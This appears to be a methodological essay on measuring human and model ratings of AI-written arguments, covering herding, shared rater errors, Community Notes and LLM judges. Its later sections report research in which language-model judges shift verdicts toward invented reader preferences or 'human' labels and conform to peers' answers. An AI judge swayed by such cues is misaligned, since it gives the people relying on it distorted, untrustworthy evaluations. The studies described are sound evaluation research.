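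Hiding the author prevents the errors that authorship labels cause, and raters can still notice real differences in quality. In *Can Large Language Models Be an Alternative to Human Evaluations?* (2023), three English teachers rated a random mixture of 200 human stories and 200 by GPT-2. They still rated the human stories higher on every quality except grammar, where the difference was unclear.

Rating can be harder when raters don't know that an AI wrote the text. In a study by Karpinska and colleagues, teachers who did not know that a machine had written some of the stories tried to work out what the author had meant by the strange passages. Their average time per story rose from 69.8 to 87.3 seconds. This is probably less of a problem with current models because they write far more coherently. But if the public will know that an AI wrote a message, ratings from people who don't see that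 label may not show how the public would receive it, so the study also needs a group that sees the label.

### Forums that hide early scores

Forums can't put their users in separate sessions, but some hide new comments' scores for a while so that the first votes have less influence on later ones. *Random Voting Effects in Social-Digital Spaces* (2015) found that a single random upvote raised the average final score of Reddit posts and a single random downvote lowered it. But in the experiment by Muchnik and colleagues, comments recovered on average from a planted downvote.

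Since 2013, Reddit has let moderators hide the scores of new comments for up to a day. In *How Collaborative Filtering Shapes Discussion on Reddit*, Tausczik and Cupani (2020) compared 34 software and data science communities that used this setting with 34 similar communities that did not.

| Result per post | Scores visible | Scores hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Received at least one reply | 71% | 80% |
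| Replies with links | 0.92 | 1.07 |
| Poor-quality replies | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Blocks of computer code in replies | 0.24 | 0.14 |

Communities that hid scores had more participation but less code writing, which takes more effort. Tausczik and Cupani suggest that visible scores reward effort but discourage participation. Each community chose whether to hide scores, so other differences between communities could explain part of these results. For example, the count of poor-quality replies included those that moderators had deleted, so stricter moderation would raise it.

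Tausczik and Cupani had also expected hidden scores to reduce the attention that early comments receive, but they found little or no evidence of this. Their test was indirect because Reddit's data did not show when people voted, so they counted words expressing agreement and disagreement and mapped who replied to whom. Reddit's setting for hiding scores is also fairly weak. Half of the communities that used it hid scores for an hour or less, and users could still sort comments by score to see which were ahead. The study therefore does not show whether hiding scores brings the final totals closer to what people would have given independently.

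Hiding scores can also prevent useful corrections. *LessWrong Shows You Social Signals Before the Comment*, a forum post, proposes hiding scores for the first hour. One commenter objects that they often upvote comments that others have unfairly downvoted, which they couldn't do without seeing the scores. Another forum, Tildes, hid its vote counts for about a week, and users gave mixed opinions in *Comment vote counts are now visible again*. One liked being free of the counts' influence, while another said the forum had felt lonelier.

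These drawbacks hardly apply to paid raters, who have to score every text and don't need an audience's approval. Researchers can therefore hide the tally until every rater has finished, instead of only for the first hour.

### How many texts each person rates

Limiting how many texts each person rates keeps a few people's habits from dominating the results. In Karpinska and colleagues' experiments, most workers rated only one or two stories, while a very few rated more than half of them. *Style Over Substance* limited each person to 20 judgements, and its 377 annotators averaged 14 each. They also had to wait 20 seconds before submitting an answer.

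A low limit leaves raters little time to learn the task. The teachers in Karpinska and colleagues' study said they needed 10 to 20 stories to settle on a standard. Practice texts whose scores don't count can help, but researchers have to pay for the extra time. Practice texts can also create a shared error. If all the good ones are long, raters may all learn to reward length.

#### Planted texts

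Scores on texts of known quality show whether raters are paying attention and whether their standards change between sessions. *Locally Typical Sampling* (2022), for example, put an attention check in every task and discarded the responses of people who failed it.

Karpinska and colleagues used human stories in a similar way, expecting them to score well. Removing workers whose median time was under 40 seconds per story eliminated about 42 per cent of the ratings on average. On the day for which they reported filtered scores, the human stories' average coherence rating rose from 3.92 to 4.33. Requiring a good record on Mechanical Turk was much less effective at identifying careful readers.

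Planted texts are harder to find for a study of persuasiveness, because a human-written argument is not necessarily convincing. Researchers could use messages whose effects on attitudes have been measured in experiments, such as some of the 172 that Broockman and colleagues tested, and check whether raters gave higher scores to the messages that had changed attitudes more. But those measurements are uncertain, and a message may become less persuasive as its issue fades from the news. Like the planted pairs that Breum and colleagues used, these messages would not show whether raters had copied one another.

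### A private verdict before anything is revealed

Sometimes raters need to see one another's opinions, for example when a panel discusses the texts. Researchers can ask each person for a private score first, which preserves an independent rating and lets the researchers measure how much the person's score changes after seeing the others' opinions.

Times Higher Education's *Reviewers change their mind after hearing from ‘peers’* describes an experiment in which academics scored research proposals and then saw ratings that supposedly came from other experts. The researchers had randomly set these ratings above or below each reviewer's own score. Of the reviewers who saw them, 47.1 per cent changed their score. Nobody did so in a control group that could also revise their scores but saw no other ratings.

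A control group is necessary because people can also change their minds without outside influence. Karpinska and colleagues had two of the teachers rescore 60 stories on which they had disagreed most, without showing them their earlier scores. One of the teachers disagreed with their own earlier score in about 20 per cent of cases. The academics in the control group may have changed their scores less because they could leave a score as it was, whereas the teachers had to give a new one. A rating study should therefore ask for the second score in the same way in every group.

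Giving a private first score may also make people less open to influence, as it did for Deutsch and Gerard's students. Liu, Jecmen and colleagues (2024), in *Testing for reviewer anchoring in peer review*, mention frequent complaints that academic reviewers revise their scores too little after authors respond to their reviews. The change in a rater's private score after seeing a tally may therefore understate how far the tally would move someone who had not yet committed to an answer.

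### Testing influence with altered tallies

To estimate how much a tally influences people who have not yet given a score, researchers can randomly assign them to see no tally, the true tally or an altered one. The altered tallies are essential because a researcher who compared only average scores could miss the influence of a true tally. Suppose people who rate an argument alone give it an average of 3.2 with a standard deviation of 1.1, and people who see a tally move their scores 30% of the way towards it. If the tally is 3.2, their average will still be 3.2, although the standard deviation will fall to 0.77.

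Suppose one group sees a tally of 3.7 and another sees 2.7. Their average ratings will be 3.35 and 3.05, a difference of 0.3 points. Dividing this by the one-point difference between the tallies gives the tally's weight, 0.3. Comparing each group with the one that saw no tally shows whether high and low tallies have equally strong effects. In the experiment by Muchnik and colleagues, they did not.

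Professional knowledge may not protect raters from this influence. *Physicians' Responses to Other Physicians' Online Drug Reviews* (Ibuka and Nakajima, 2026) reports that when randomly chosen doctors saw reference evaluations while rating drugs, their ratings moved strongly towards those evaluations. The effect might be smaller for ratings of persuasiveness, though, because doctors can reasonably treat colleagues' experience with a drug as evidence.

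Any tally of earlier scores that raters see should stay fixed during the experiment. If it changes with each new score, every rater can affect all the later ones, and a thousand people may provide only one example of how a tally develops. Salganik and colleagues got several examples in Music Lab by splitting participants into separate groups, each with its own tally.

#### Telling raters afterwards

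Showing raters an altered tally deceives them, so researchers have a duty to debrief them. Researchers should explain which number was false and why they used it, and let raters withdraw their answers. This is especially important when the texts are political, because raters may have changed their opinion to match a majority that did not exist. Online raters may close the page before reaching the explanation, so researchers should also send it to them.

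Researchers can avoid inventing a tally by showing each new rater the average of a randomly chosen batch of five real ratings, with an accurate note that it comes from five earlier raters. By chance, some will see a high average and others a low one. The researchers can then estimate the weight raters give the displayed average from how much their scores rise as it rises. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 1.1, the batch averages have a standard deviation of 1.1 / √5, or about 0.49. That is about the same variation as tallies set half a point above and below the mean would have, so the test needs a similar number of people.

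### How many raters a study needs

Suppose researchers want to detect a weight of 0.2 using two tallies that are one point apart, which would produce a difference of 0.2 points between the groups. A standard deviation of 1.1 is realistic, since the crowd scores that Karpinska and colleagues collected had standard deviations from about 0.9 to 1.4. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the 5 per cent significance level, the calculation is

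raters per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 1.1² / 0.2² ≈ 475

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the chance of detection. Detecting a difference half as large would require four times as many people, or about 1,900 per group.

These figures assume that everyone rates alone. If people rate in rooms of 20, and the scores of any two people in the same room have a correlation of 0.05, each group needs 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95 times as many people, which is about 926 people, or 47 rooms. This factor is the number of raters divided by the effective number. The table shows how the requirement changes with room size and correlation.

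| People per room | Correlation 0.05 | Correlation 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 475 | 475 |
| 5 | 570 | 665 |
| 20 | 926 | 1,378 |
| 75 | 2,232 | 3,989 |

In this plan, everyone in a room sees the same tally, so each group needs many rooms as well as enough people. The British debate experiment had only one room for each approval line.

A private first score can reduce the number of raters needed, because researchers can then compare changes in score instead of final scores. If each person's two scores have a correlation of 0.8, the change has a standard deviation of about 0.70, and 190 lone raters per group are enough to detect a 0.2-point difference. Without the first score, each group would need 475. But if committing to a first score halves the tally's effect, the difference falls to 0.1 points and each group needs 760 raters.

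All these numbers are for a single text. If 475 people see one AI-written argument with a high tally and another 475 see it with a low one, the result may not hold for other arguments. To estimate how much tallies influence ratings of AI-written arguments in general, researchers need to spread the raters over many texts and show each text with a high tally to some raters and a low tally to others.

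## How can ratings be combined and checked when their errors are shared?

Suppose five raters each say which of two arguments is more persuasive, and each has a 70 per cent chance of being right. If their errors are independent, the majority is right about 84 per cent of the time. If two of them copy a third, those three votes always form the majority, so the panel is right only 70 per cent of the time, the same as a single rater. An organiser who knew which two had copied could drop their votes, and the majority of the remaining three would be right about 78 per cent of the time.

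A finished set of ratings rarely shows who copied whom. The usual methods of combining ratings either assume that no one copied or can correct only some kinds of shared error.

### Strengths from pairwise choices

Breum and colleagues ranked styles of argument with the Bradley-Terry model, in which each text has a strength and the odds that one text beats another are the ratio of their strengths. If argument A beats B in 60 per cent of comparisons, the odds are 1.5 to 1. If B also beats C in 60 per cent, the predicted odds that A beats C are 1.5 × 1.5, or 2.25 to 1, which is a 69 per cent chance. Researchers can therefore rank fifty arguments without comparing every pair.

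This model works only if a single scale fits the raters. Suppose a third of them rank three arguments A, B, C from best to worst, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two votes to one. The model gives all three arguments the same strength, so it predicts a tie for each pair.

The model also treats every choice as separate evidence. If A wins 60 of 100 comparisons with B, its estimated strength is 1.5 times B's, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 1.0 to 2.2. If half of those choices were copies of the other half, the correct interval is about 0.9 to 2.6, and B could easily be the stronger argument. Researchers can get more honest intervals by resampling whole raters, or whole rooms of raters, instead of single choices. But that does nothing about a cue that affects everybody. If raters favour longer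 texts, long texts get higher strengths. An extra term can estimate this preference:

log-odds that A beats B = (log strength of A − log strength of B) + b × (length of A − length of B)

The researchers can then compare strengths as if all the texts were equally long. But the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that length can help an AI persuade. If so, correcting for length would remove part of what the study is meant to measure.

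### Weighting raters by how often they agree

Some raters are better than others, and a method that A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published in 1979 estimates how much better without needing an answer key. For questions with two possible answers, a simple version works like this:

1. Take the majority verdict on each item as a provisional answer.
2. Estimate each rater's accuracy, a, as the share of items on which they match the provisional answers.
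3. Work out new answers, giving each rater's vote a weight of ln(a / (1 − a)).
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the answers stop changing.

A rater who is right 90 per cent of the time has a weight of 2.20, which is more than the combined weight of 2.03 for five raters who are each right 60 per cent of the time (0.41 each). The full method estimates a separate error rate for each kind of mistake, so it can allow for a rater who calls too many weak arguments strong.

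The calculation assumes that raters' errors are independent given the true answer. When they are not, it can give more weight to raters who copy one another. Suppose the five raters from the start of this section judge hundreds of pairs. The three who always match form every majority, so their estimated accuracy is close to 100 per cent. The other two agree with them 58 per cent of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), so their estimated accuracy falls from 70 to 58 per cent. The final verdicts are right 70 per cent of the time, the same as under a simple majority vote, but the method rates them as nearly certain.

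The same arithmetic can expose copying. Two independent raters with accuracies a and b should agree on a fraction a × b + (1 − a) × (1 − b) of the items. If two people who are each right 70 per cent of the time agree on 95 per cent of items instead of 58, they are copying, sharing a chatbot or responding to the same cue. This check requires some items with known answers, because the raters' accuracies have to be measured separately from their agreement.

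*The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (Guerra, Qu and Hu, 2026) describes a related method for scores from 1 to 5. Its model estimates how severe each judge is and how sharply each one separates good answers from bad, and it uses answers already known to be right or wrong to fix the scale.

### The surprisingly popular answer

Majority votes also fail when only a few people know the decisive fact. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, proposed asking each person to answer and to predict how everyone else will answer. Their rule chooses the answer that wins more votes than people predicted.

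Their example is the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes, because they know it is a large and historic city. Those who know that the capital is Harrisburg say no, and expect to be outnumbered. Suppose 60 per cent of people would say yes if Philadelphia were not the capital, and 90 per cent if it were. People who know both figures, but not which applies, will predict a yes vote between 60 and 90 per cent. The actual yes vote is 60 per cent, so "no" gets more votes than predicted and is the right answer.

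The same could happen with an AI-written argument that rests on a false statistic. Suppose 100 raters say whether the argument is sound.

| Own answer | Raters | Average prediction of the share who will say "sound" |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 65 | 85% |
| Unsound | 35 | 70% |

On average, the 100 raters predict that about 80 per cent will call the argument sound, but only 65 per cent do. "Unsound" gets 35 per cent of the votes, more than the predicted 20 or so, so the rule selects it.

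Prelec and colleagues tested the surprisingly popular rule on 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and artwork prices. It made 21.3 per cent fewer errors than majority voting. The artwork questions are the most similar to ratings with shared errors. Everyone knew that expensive works are rare, and a majority vote counts that shared knowledge once for every voter. For a $100,000 work, the average art professional had a 30 per cent chance of pricing it above $30,000, but the majority of the professional panel did so only 10 per cent of the time. The surprisingly popular rule needed only about a quarter of the votes, rather than half, to classify a work as expensive.

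The gain was smaller (14 per cent) for general knowledge questions on Mechanical Turk. Respondents mostly predicted splits close to 50–50, so the rule seldom overturned the majority.

The rule depends on raters sharing a rough idea of how the vote would go if each answer were true. They must also vote and predict without seeing a tally. Someone who can see that 65 per cent have said "sound" so far will predict about 65 per cent, which removes the gap between predicted and actual votes that the rule relies on.

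A method that can overturn the majority's answer suits only some questions about persuasion. It can help when a few raters know that a statistic is false or have good reason to expect that a message will backfire. But if the study asks whether most of the public would call an argument convincing, the majority answer in a representative sample is right by definition, and overturning it would create an error.

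### Agreement between people who usually disagree

Community Notes, the fact-checking system on X (formerly Twitter), deals with political camps whose members tend to err in the same direction. Users write notes that add context to misleading posts, and other users rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. According to *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026), X replaced a simple majority rule on 28 February 2022 with an algorithm that looks for agreement across viewpoints. *Birdwatch* (2022), which uses the system's earlier name, sets out the model:

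predicted rating = overall tendency + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's slant)

The algorithm estimates all these quantities from the ratings, without being told any rater's politics. It finds the values that best reproduce who rated what as helpful. Suppose it has placed 80 raters at −1 on the viewpoint scale and 20 at +1. To keep the arithmetic simple, the table leaves out leniency and the overall tendency.

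| | Helpful, 80 raters at −1 | Helpful, 20 raters at +1 | Helpful, all raters | Note's slant | Note's helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 100% | 0% | 80% | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Note B | 70% | 70% | 70% | 0 | 0.7 |

Note A wins a majority vote, but note B has the higher helpfulness score because the slant term accounts for the split over note A. In the 2022 version, X showed a note publicly if its score was at least 0.40 and marked it as not helpful if its score was −0.08 or below. Notes with scores in between needed more ratings.

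The method assumes that a single line can describe the main disagreement among raters. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) explains that the algorithm gives each rater only one viewpoint number to avoid overfitting, or mistaking chance patterns for real ones. If raters also divide over, say, trust in scientists, the model can miss that division. An error that both camps share, such as a liking for fluent prose, remains in the helpfulness score.

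A similar algorithm could combine supporters' and opponents' ratings of AI-written arguments about a tax, and would correct for having too many supporters among the raters. It would find arguments that both sides rate as convincing. These may not be the arguments that change the most minds, since an argument that persuades undecided people may still annoy firm opponents.

Raters can also organise. Columbia Journalism Review's *As tech companies further embrace Community Notes, Tow Center speaks to contributors* describes how the owner of a Telegram channel asked its more than 160,000 subscribers to rate a note as unhelpful. The note had reached helpful status about three hours after it was proposed, and lost that status after about a day. *Gaming Consensus* (2026) reports that X has added defences, including a check for groups of raters who act together and a waiting period in which provisionally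 helpful notes collect more ratings. Another filter removes raters who regularly disagree with the consensus. That may catch vandals, but like the Dawid-Skene method it treats agreement as a sign of quality, so it could also remove people who were right when most others were wrong.

#### Notes written by AI

Since September 2025, AI systems have also been able to propose notes. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) had proposed that both people and models could write notes but only people should rate them. Miller, Baxter and colleagues, who work on the system at SpaceXAI, report in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026) that one AI writer produced 41 per cent of all proposed notes in June 2026 and 52 per cent of those that reached helpful status.

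Raters know which notes come from an AI because the rating form labels them in purple text. Once a note reaches helpful status, it appears under the post for everyone, so later raters can see that earlier raters approved of it. Ratings of successful notes are therefore not all independent, and those made after the status appears are worth analyzing separately. It is less clear whether the form shows a note's status before the note is shown publicly.

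Early ratings can also determine whether a note survives. The AI writer checks its notes every 60 seconds and deletes those it predicts will fail, sometimes after only three or four ratings. This saves volunteers' time, but if the first three raters are unusually harsh, the note can be deleted before anyone else can correct them. One of the models behind the writer has also learned from what people found helpful in the past, so if raters share a weakness for a certain tone, it will tend to produce notes in that tone.

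*AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) is an independent test that gives a better idea of how raters compare AI notes with human ones. It used 108,169 ratings to compare 1,614 notes from the researchers' own AI writer with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. On a scale from 0 (not helpful) to 1 (helpful), politically central raters scored the AI notes about 0.10 higher, even though the notes carried an AI label. The estimated lead was also about 0.10 for raters left of centre (−0.5 on the viewpoint scale), but only about 0.01 for those right of centre (+0.5).

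Only 13 per cent of the AI notes reached helpful status, compared with 18 per cent of the human ones. X gave AI writers access to a post only after enough users had flagged it, so the human note came first in 66 per cent of cases where a post had both. Human notes received a median of 51 ratings and AI notes 22, and the algorithm pulls the scores of notes with few ratings towards zero. Li and Bakker therefore recalculated the scores using only ratings from people who had rated every note on a post. The AI notes then scored slightly higher (0.21 against 0.18), and there was no significant difference in how many reached helpful status.

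Using the same raters for both notes removes differences between groups of raters, but reading one note can still affect how someone rates the other. Li and Bakker do not know which note each person read first. Someone who learned the facts from a human note may have found the AI note clearer, or redundant. The ratings also measure how helpful a fact-check is rather than how persuasive it is.

### Signs of herding in finished data

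Researchers who know the order of the ratings or each rater's group can look for signs that raters influenced one another, even after the ratings have been collected. Each sign could have other causes, so it helps to look for more than one.

#### Order

Whether scores rise or fall over time is weak evidence of whether raters influenced one another. If an early score is high by chance and raises all the later ones, scores can stay flat despite the influence. A trend can also appear without influence if enthusiastic raters happened to rate first. High early scores followed by high later scores for the same item don't show influence either, because a good argument would produce that pattern on its own.

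A better test requires a separate group whose members rated the same items alone. For each item, the researchers subtract that group's average from the average of the first five scores, and then from the average of the later scores. If raters were independent, the early error on an item should predict almost nothing about the later one. In the sugar-tax example, where everyone enters the midpoint between their own opinion and the running average, scores 6 to 50 would on average be off by about a quarter of the first five raters' error. The separate group should be large because its own chance error enters both differences and makes them look related, although with 100 people this adds only about 0.05 to the slope of the later difference against the early one.

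Hashemi, Ji and colleagues made a similar comparison in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026). They tested whether a song's popularity among the first 30 choosers predicted its later popularity better than its popularity among people who chose alone. In the human data from Music Lab, early popularity was the better predictor only when the website sorted songs by download count.

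#### Spread

Showing raters an average narrows the spread of their scores, so the amount of narrowing gives a rough estimate of how much weight they give the average. If the standard deviation is 0.8 for raters who see the average and 1.1 for raters who work alone, the weight is about 1 − 0.8 / 1.1, or 0.27. With 100 ratings in each group, chance can easily shift each standard deviation by 0.08, so a small reduction is weak evidence of influence.

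Raters may also use a narrower range of scores as they get used to the task. Comparing raters who are equally far into their own sessions, but who rate an item at different points in its history, helps separate the effect of practice from herding. Urano and Thompson's experiment with photographs showed that a stable spread of scores does not rule out influence.

#### Separate groups

Differences between groups that rated the same item apart from one another are the most informative sign, as long as the organisers assigned people to groups at random. If ratings are independent, the averages of groups of n people should vary only by chance, and this ratio should be close to 1:

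n × (variance of the group averages) / (variance of scores within groups)

Suppose eight groups of 50 people rate an argument. Scores within each group have a standard deviation of 1, so chance would give the eight averages a standard deviation of about 0.14. If it is actually 0.30, the ratio is 50 × 0.09 / 1 = 4.5, far above the value of about 2 that chance would exceed one time in twenty. The ratio also gives an estimate of r, the correlation between the errors of two people in the same group:

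r = (ratio − 1) / (ratio + n − 1) = 3.5 / 53.5 ≈ 0.065

By the formula for the effective number of raters, each group of 50 is then worth about 12 independent people.

Groups can also agree with one another and all be wrong. If a misleading label shifts every group's ratings in the same direction, the ratio stays near 1. Detecting this error requires comparing the group averages with an outside reference, such as ratings from people who saw no label.

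### Are model judges a sound check?

A model judge could provide such a reference cheaply, though its verdicts may not match people's. Researchers can ask it about each text in a fresh session, without showing it a tally or its earlier verdicts. Even so, models that never see one another's answers can share many errors, as Kohli's nine judges did.

Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, tested this with 3,016 pairs of replies from r/ChangeMyView. Both replies in a pair answered the same post, but only one had earned a delta, the forum's marker for a changed view. Eight models, in the role of the poster, classified each reply separately as having changed their view or not. Their agreement with the real posters, measured by Cohen's kappa, ranged from 0.079 for GPT-4o mini to 0.178 for GPT-5.5, not far above the chance level of 0. The models were wrong on 41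 to 46 per cent of replies, compared with 50 per cent for a coin toss.

Some of that error comes from using deltas as the target, since each delta records one person's decision and another person with the same opinion might have decided differently. But the models also made systematic mistakes. They agreed with one another considerably more than with people, so averaging the eight would preserve much of the error. Posters were more likely to award a delta to replies that brought in new material, while the models favoured replies that stayed close to the original post. The models also gave too little weight to emotional appeals and too much to signs of credibility.

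#### Labels, order and other readers

Information around a text also affects how models judge it. *Presentation Sensitivity in Typed Decision Models for Subjective Text Evaluation* (Agrawal and Mamidi, 2026) tested three models built to return choices and scores instead of written answers: Jev, Clef Flash and Perplexity Decider. The models made 702,000 judgments of jokes, helpful replies and summaries while the researchers changed the presentation but not the texts.

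| Change | Largest effect | Model and task |
|---|---|---|
| Moving a text from first to second place | +6.1 points | Jev, summaries |
| Swapping "AI" and "human" labels | +32.1 points for the text labelled human | Clef Flash, summaries |
| Swapping claims that 80% or 20% of readers preferred a text | +27.8 points for the endorsed text | Perplexity Decider, humour |

The points are changes in the probability that the model gives to a text. Order effects differed in direction between models, and Clef Flash showed almost none. The models usually favoured texts labelled as human-written, much as Mechanical Turk workers did. Only the invented reader preferences raised the probability of the favoured text for every model on every task, although the models had been instructed to judge only the text.

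Giving the same answer to a repeated request is poor evidence that a model is reliable. When Agrawal and Mamidi repeated a request about two jokes unchanged, Perplexity Decider switched its choice in only 0.08 per cent of cases. When they swapped the reader preferences, it switched in 40.4 per cent. A researcher who had checked only repeated requests would have found the model almost perfectly reliable.

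Guerra and colleagues had six models rate identical answers to factual questions, with and without six other responses to the same question that supposedly came from named people. Mistral-7B gave higher ratings when those people were all correct and lower ratings when they were all wrong. Four models did the reverse, perhaps because a middling answer looks better beside a bad one, and one hardly changed. The average rating across such judges could stay about the same even if nearly every judge's ratings had shifted. Most of the models were small, and ratings of persuasiveness may show a different pattern, but the test is easy to repeat by collecting each verdict once with the extra material and once without.

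#### Herding among models

Language models also change their answers to match others, especially on matters of opinion. Cho, Guntuku and Ungar (2025), in *Herd Behavior*, first recorded a model's answers to multiple-choice questions and then showed it a peer that preferred the model's second choice. The model switched in 61 and 69 per cent of cases on two sets of opinion questions, but in only 9 per cent on a set of science questions. Instructions to increase or reduce conformity had little effect, so telling a model judge to ignore other verdicts is probably not enough to stop it from conforming.

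Hashemi and colleagues tested whether such switching builds up in a crowd. They repeated the design of Music Lab with 13 models and 48 newly generated songs. Each AI agent picked four songs from a list of titles, read the lyrics and decided which to recommend. For each model, 1,440 agents chose without seeing other agents' recommendations. Each of the others joined one of 16 separate worlds of 720 agents, where they could see how many recommendations each song had received so far. In half of these worlds, the list also put the most recommended songs first.

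To measure herding, the researchers compared each song's share of recommendations in a world, p, with its share among agents who saw no counts, q. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum of p × ln(p / q) over all songs, which is zero when the shares match. On average, the models' divergence was about nine times that of the people in Music Lab when songs were listed in random order, and about four times when they were listed by popularity.

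Those multiples exaggerate how far the shares are from where they should be, because the measure grows roughly with the square of that distance. If two songs should each get half the recommendations, a 60–40 split gives a divergence of 0.020 and an 80–20 split gives 0.193. The second split is three times as far from even as the first, but its divergence is more than nine times as large.

The models also recovered less often than the people in Music Lab, whose later choices nearly always moved closer to independent taste. The models' average change was about zero when the list was ordered by popularity. More capable models herded less, and GPT-5 came close to the human level in that condition. The comparison with people is loose because the people listened to music and chose what to download, whereas the agents read lyrics and had to assess exactly four songs. All the agents in a world also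 ran on the same model, so they were more alike than a group of people would be.

A rating study can prevent a model judge from being influenced by other verdicts by not showing them to it. Errors that the judge shares with other judges are harder to handle, and the only way to find them is to test the judge on items whose quality is already known. When Guerra and colleagues did this, their judges gave correct answers an average of 3.91 out of 5 and wrong answers 2.32. When shown the right answer, the same judges gave correct answers 4.90 and wrong ones 1.60. The checks on their statistical model had not revealed this problem, because they test whether the estimates are stable, not whether the ratings reflect the quality of the answers.

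Messages whose effects on attitudes have been measured in experiments can be used to test a model judge as well as human raters. If the judge picks the more effective message in 60 per cent of pairs, a study would need about 200 pairs to have a good chance of distinguishing it from random guessing, and more if the experiments measured the effects imprecisely. The experiments' results should be unpublished, because published results may have been in the model's training data.
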